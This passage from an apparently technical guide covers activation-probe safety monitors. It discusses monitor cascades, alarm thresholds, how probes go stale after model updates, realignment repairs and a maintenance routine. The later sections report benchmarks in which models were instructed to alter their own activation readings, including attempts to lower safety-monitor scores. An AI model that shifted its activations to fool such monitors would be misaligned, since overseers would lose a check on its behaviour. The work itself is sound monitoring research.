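| Stop the reply or the agent | A harmless user gets no help | About 0.01% |

Even a weak monitor can be useful for logging, but nobody can read 15,000 entries a day. Someone who reads 100 a day at random would find a true alarm about once every 15 days. Reading the highest-scoring entries first should find more true alarms if the score ranks unsafe cases well. Logs of flagged prompts also contain users' private text, so the operator needs rules on who may read them and when to delete them.

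Two ordinary monitors used in sequence can reach a very low false-positive rate. If the first wrongly flags 1% of about 100,000 harmless prompts a day, it passes on about 1,000. If the second wrongly flags 1% of those, 10 false alarms remain, a rate of 0.01%, which a single monitor can hardly reach. This assumes that the two monitors' errors are unrelated. If both tend to wrongly flag questions about computer security, the second might flag 10% of what it receives and leave 100 false alarms. The operator should therefore measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on harmless prompts that the first has flagged. The second monitor could be a language model, as in the filter experiments with high-stakes probes.

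**Slowing down** could mean limiting a chat user's further requests, or holding an agent's tool call until the second check has finished or a person has approved it. Holding the call suits actions such as sending an email or deleting files, which are hard to undo and where a delay of a few seconds does little harm.

**Stopping.** If a share $q$ of alarms is correct, an unsafe reply does harm $H$ and a wrongly blocked one costs $C$, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile when

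$$qH > (1-q)\,C$$

$H$ must be about 1,500 times $C$ at a false-positive rate of 15%, but only about equal to $C$ at a rate of 0.01%. An operator might accept a ratio of 1,500 for an agent that controls laboratory equipment, but not for a homework assistant.

The response to an alarm should also match what the detector's labels recorded. An alarm for an unusual prompt is a reason to look more closely, and an alarm for a harmful request is a reason to check the reply before the user sees it, but neither shows that the model has done anything unsafe. A deception alarm is even weaker evidence. Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could help with an audit alongside other tools, but that current ones cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A deception alarm could justify checking the agent's files and past actions for anything that contradicts its statements.

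The forum reply lists ownership and a response path among the requirements for using such readings in a real audit. The operator of a live monitor has to decide in advance who receives an alarm at night, and whether the agent waits or continues if nobody answers.

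## Keeping a monitor valid when the model changes

After calibrating a monitor, an operator may compress the model to save memory, fine-tune it for a new task or replace it with the next release. The monitor's weights and threshold, however, were set using the old version's hidden states. A monitor that has lost accuracy for this reason is called stale.

### How often updates make a probe stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated copies. The four monitors were trained to detect harmful requests, private data, high-stakes situations, and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. XSTest mixes dangerous prompts with harmless ones that use similar words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Duan calls the XSTest probe a refusal monitor, but its labels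 record which prompts a model should refuse, not which ones it did refuse.

The twelve updates were of two kinds. Five were forms of quantization, which stores the weights in fewer bits. The other seven were fine-tunes with LoRA, a method that leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and Duan's setting of rank 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. Three of these adapters were trained for general instruction following, safety behaviour and the removal of private data. Three more updates were the same adapters merged permanently into the weights. The last update, QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on top of a 4-bit model.

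Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample is one test cell. The full grid, with six layers and five samples, would have 2,880 cells, but three quantized formats did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quantization, 8 or 4 bits (bitsandbytes) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
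| Quantization, weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

With any cut-off between 0.03 and 0.07, the rate stays under 7% for quantization and above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the cause is the change in the weights, not how the software applies it. QLoRA's higher rate is harder to interpret because it comes from one safety adapter, while the LoRA rate averages three adapters.

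The 2,520 cells come from only two models, and many differ only in the examples used to train the probe. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to trust for these models, but the exact percentages may not hold for others.

### Why some monitors fail more often

| Monitor | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false positives | Large drops |
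|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Private data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

These rates include the quantized models, which showed almost no change. Among the fine-tuned models alone, the private-data monitor had a large drop in 82 to 86% of cells.

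Duan suggests that private data is a narrow, surface-level property, which a model may represent along minor directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the adapters also retrained how the model handles private data. This retraining cannot fully explain why the private-data monitor got worse, because the safety adapters retrained refusal and left the refusal monitor mostly intact.

The 0.05 threshold also explains part of the difference. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the classes must shrink by 35% for a probe to fall from 0.993 to 0.943, but by only 19% for it to fall from 0.848 to 0.798. The same loss of separation is therefore more likely to count as a large drop for a monitor that was weak to begin with.

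Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much less damage. He trained probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a reasoning version that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's output. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Duan's most stable monitor also came from XSTest, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but larger rotations did not go with larger losses, so measuring the angle cannot replace retesting the probe.

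### What AUROC hides

The high-stakes monitor lost only 0.014 in AUROC but missed far more unsafe cases at a 1% false-positive rate. We would expect about this many more misses if scores were normally distributed, because an AUROC of 0.983 would then correspond to catching 75% of unsafe cases at that rate, and 0.969 to catching 62%. However, Duan's figures at 1% are noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so the one or two highest-scoring negatives set the threshold.

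An update can also make a fixed threshold flag too many clean prompts without changing AUROC. Suppose scores on clean prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, clean and unsafe alike, AUROC stays the same, but the monitor flags 9% of clean prompts.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how model updates affect a probe's false-positive rate, using 18 test cases from 16 pairs of public models. Each probe and its 1% threshold came from the older model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases, most of which were updates from a base model to its chat version. The other nine were mostly updates from one chat version or training stage to the next. The rate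 at least doubled in two of these, one of which also started from a base model, and fell by more than half in another.

The worst rise in the share of clean prompts flagged was in Mistral-7B v0.1, from 1.01% in the base model to 15.12% in the chat version, while AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.911. Between the first two chat versions of Mistral-7B, the share of harmful prompts the monitor caught fell from 74% to 37%, though it also flagged about a twentieth as many clean prompts, which an operator might welcome. None of the 18 cases met Duan's definition of a large drop.

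### Repairing a probe without new labels

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cells tested. The information was still present in the activations, but the old probes used the wrong direction to detect it.

Suppose the old model gives a harmful prompt the state (3, 1) and a harmless one (−3, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) scores them 3 and −3. If an update swaps the two coordinates, the states become (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the probe scores both 1. Swapping the coordinates back before applying the probe restores the original scores.

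Realignment estimates such a correction from data. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and finds the matrix $M$ that best turns each new state $x'_i$ into the old state $x_i$, for example by least squares:

$$\min_M \sum_i \|M x'_i - x_i\|^2$$

The old probe then takes $Mx'$ as input instead of $x'$. For a linear probe, $w\cdot(Mx') = (M^{\top}w)\cdot x'$, so the operator can calculate the new weights $M^{\top}w$ once and store them. This adds no extra computation when the probe runs. With hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, $M$ has 16.8 million entries, so fitting it on a few thousand prompts requires a penalty or another restriction to avoid fitting noise.

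Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair. Realignment repaired the other 111, of which 51 were private-data monitors. The test for success was lenient, because a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as repaired at 0.85, but the reported recoveries were better than the test required. Private-data probes returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update, and harmful-request probes to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. Shuffling the pairs, so that the matrix matched states from different prompts, made the probes worse, which confirms that the repair depended on correct pairing.

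Realignment restores a probe's ranking of prompts more reliably than it restores the threshold's false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim fitted an unrestricted matrix with a penalty on large entries, AUROC held up, but the false-positive rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their cases. Restricting the matrix to rotations and reflections reduced this to 13 of 27. Choosing a new threshold from the updated model's scores on stored clean prompts brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine first-phase cases. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

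A different probe design avoids some of the problem. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of 300 to 600 reference prompts and train the probe on those angles. The probe has to read every layer, but after an update the operator only has to run the reference prompts through the new model. These probes kept their accuracy better than standard ones after updates. They also worked across model families, though less well. On one set of unsafe replies, mean AUROC was 0.949 on the original model and 0.864 on a different one.

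### What remains untested

Duan tested only linear probes, so the results don't show how long fixed statistics or anomaly scores stay valid. Anomaly scores may be more fragile, because a fine-tune that shifts many coordinates slightly could make every prompt look unusual. But building an anomaly score requires only clean prompts, so the operator can rebuild it after an update.

Fixed statistics may or may not remain valid for monitoring when the model changes. Instruction tuning left the largest activation of Qwen2.5-1.5B unchanged, so an alarm for gross faults in the middle layers might still work after fine-tuning. An alarm on entropy trends might not, because the trend direction that indicated a harmful prompt differed between model families. Until someone tests this, the operator should measure the normal ranges again after every change to the weights.

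### A maintenance routine

The following triggers fit the evidence so far:

| Change | What to check before the new version goes live |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, a new adapter or a new release | Every monitor, on clean and labelled prompts |
| Quantization | False alarms on clean prompts, and a small labelled sample |
| Merging an adapter that has already passed | False alarms on clean prompts |
| New chat template, system prompt or serving software | False alarms on clean prompts in the new format |

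**Before the update**, the operator should save these items from the old model:

- the probe's weights, its standardization values, its layer and token position, and its threshold
- at least 1,000 clean prompts from real use, with their old scores
- the labelled test set
- the old hidden states for a few thousand varied prompts, or the old model itself, since realignment is impossible without them.

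With 4,096 coordinates in 16-bit format, the states of 5,000 prompts at one layer fill about 41 MB.

**After the update**, the work goes from the easiest step to the hardest:

1. Score the stored clean prompts with the new model and count the alarms. At a 1% target, 5,000 prompts should give about 50. A count above 100 or below 25 means the rate has doubled or halved.
2. Score the labelled set, and record the share of unsafe cases caught at the threshold as well as AUROC.
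3. If AUROC is intact but the rate has moved, set a new threshold on the clean prompts.
4. If AUROC has fallen, realign the probe, set a new threshold and repeat the first two steps on prompts that played no part in the repair.
5. If the probe is still too weak, label examples from the new model and retrain it.

Monitors that can stop a reply or an agent should be re-checked first, because their errors do the most damage. Monitors for narrow details such as private data should be next, along with any that were already weak. An operator with dozens of monitors could rank them by predicted risk. Duan trained a predictor to do this from facts known before the update, and re-checking the riskiest 30% of cells found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler selection methods did. Most of the predictor's accuracy came from just four inputs, which were the language model, the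 monitor, the layer and the type of update. An operator with only a few monitors would find it easier to check them all.

Passing these checks shows that the monitor still works, but the model may have stopped refusing harmful requests. Detecting that requires the separate test for lost safety training.

### Readings that change on instruction

A prompt can also change a reading, without any change to the weights, by telling the model what to think about. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 open models of 4 to 744 billion parameters to copy a sentence exactly while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. To find a direction for bread, they took the hidden state at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average hidden state for 99 unrelated words. They then measured how far the hidden states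 of the copied sentence lay along that direction.

The team measured six things: whether the signal rose on request, fell below its usual level when the prompt said not to think of bread, followed a requested intensity from 1 to 4, appeared in the requested part of the sentence, reached every type of word, and concentrated at a requested layer. They converted each measure to a scale on which 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, took the geometric mean $G$, and reported $2G-1$. The table shows selected models, with the last two columns in standard deviations of the reading without any instruction.

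| Model | Overall score | Rise on request | Extra effect at the named layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.538 | 14.0 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.456 | 12.9 | −0.02 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 12.8 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.400 | 10.3 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.175 | 2.4 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.059 | 0.7 | −0.01 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score of the 25 models and GPT-OSS 120B the lowest, so neither size nor general ability predicts the result. No model could place the effect at a named layer, and most could not push the signal much below its usual level. A model with no control on those two measures and full control on the other four would score 0.59, so Llama's 0.538 is close to the most one could expect without them.

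The effect was concentrated in the deeper half of the network, so operators have a reason to prefer earlier layers when those work equally well. It can change even the simplest statistics, such as the activation norm, which fell in later layers of Gemma 3 27B when the model was told not to think about a concept.

### Control, or a record of the task

The benchmark first appeared in a post, *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, where a reader questioned whether it measures control. To follow the instruction, a model has to keep some record of it, such as "extra topic: bread, strength: 3", and that record could produce the signal. Likewise, "don't think about bread" could leave a record along another direction, where a probe for bread would miss it.

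The benchmark's developers replied that this was possible but within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. The reader answered that "control" was then a stretch. The developers said they did not see a precise difference, since the models do respond differently to instructions about their activations. They regard whether a model would do this unprompted, in pursuit of some other task, as a question about its tendencies rather than its abilities.

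The prompt's wording changes the telemetry readings under either interpretation, but the reader's point matters for what one infers about the model. This test does not show a model changing its readings for a purpose of its own.

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of control in a harder test. The test gave ten models of 9 to 32 billion parameters a score computed from their activations and instructed them to raise or lower it over 30 turns. The software supplied the same sentence as the reply each time, so the models could not change the score by choosing different words. Three models, all of 27 billion parameters or more, moved the score in the requested direction, by 0.4 to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In a similar test with six safety monitors, no model lowered the scores on average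 when instructed to.

The two tests evidently measure different things. Qwen 3.5 9B had one of the highest scores on the copying benchmark but showed no clear effect here, while Qwen 3.6 27B scored only 0.136 on the benchmark and was one of the three models that showed a clear effect.

The safety monitors' scores also drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the models saw real scores or random ones. The test repeated one sentence for 20 turns, which is artificial, but a drift that large could push scores across a fixed threshold without any change in behaviour. Operators who monitor long conversations should therefore include clean conversations of similar length in the calibration set and check the false-positive rate separately for early and late turns.

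Determined attackers can weaken a monitor, and so can training a model against it, which Kowalski and colleagues advise developers not to do.
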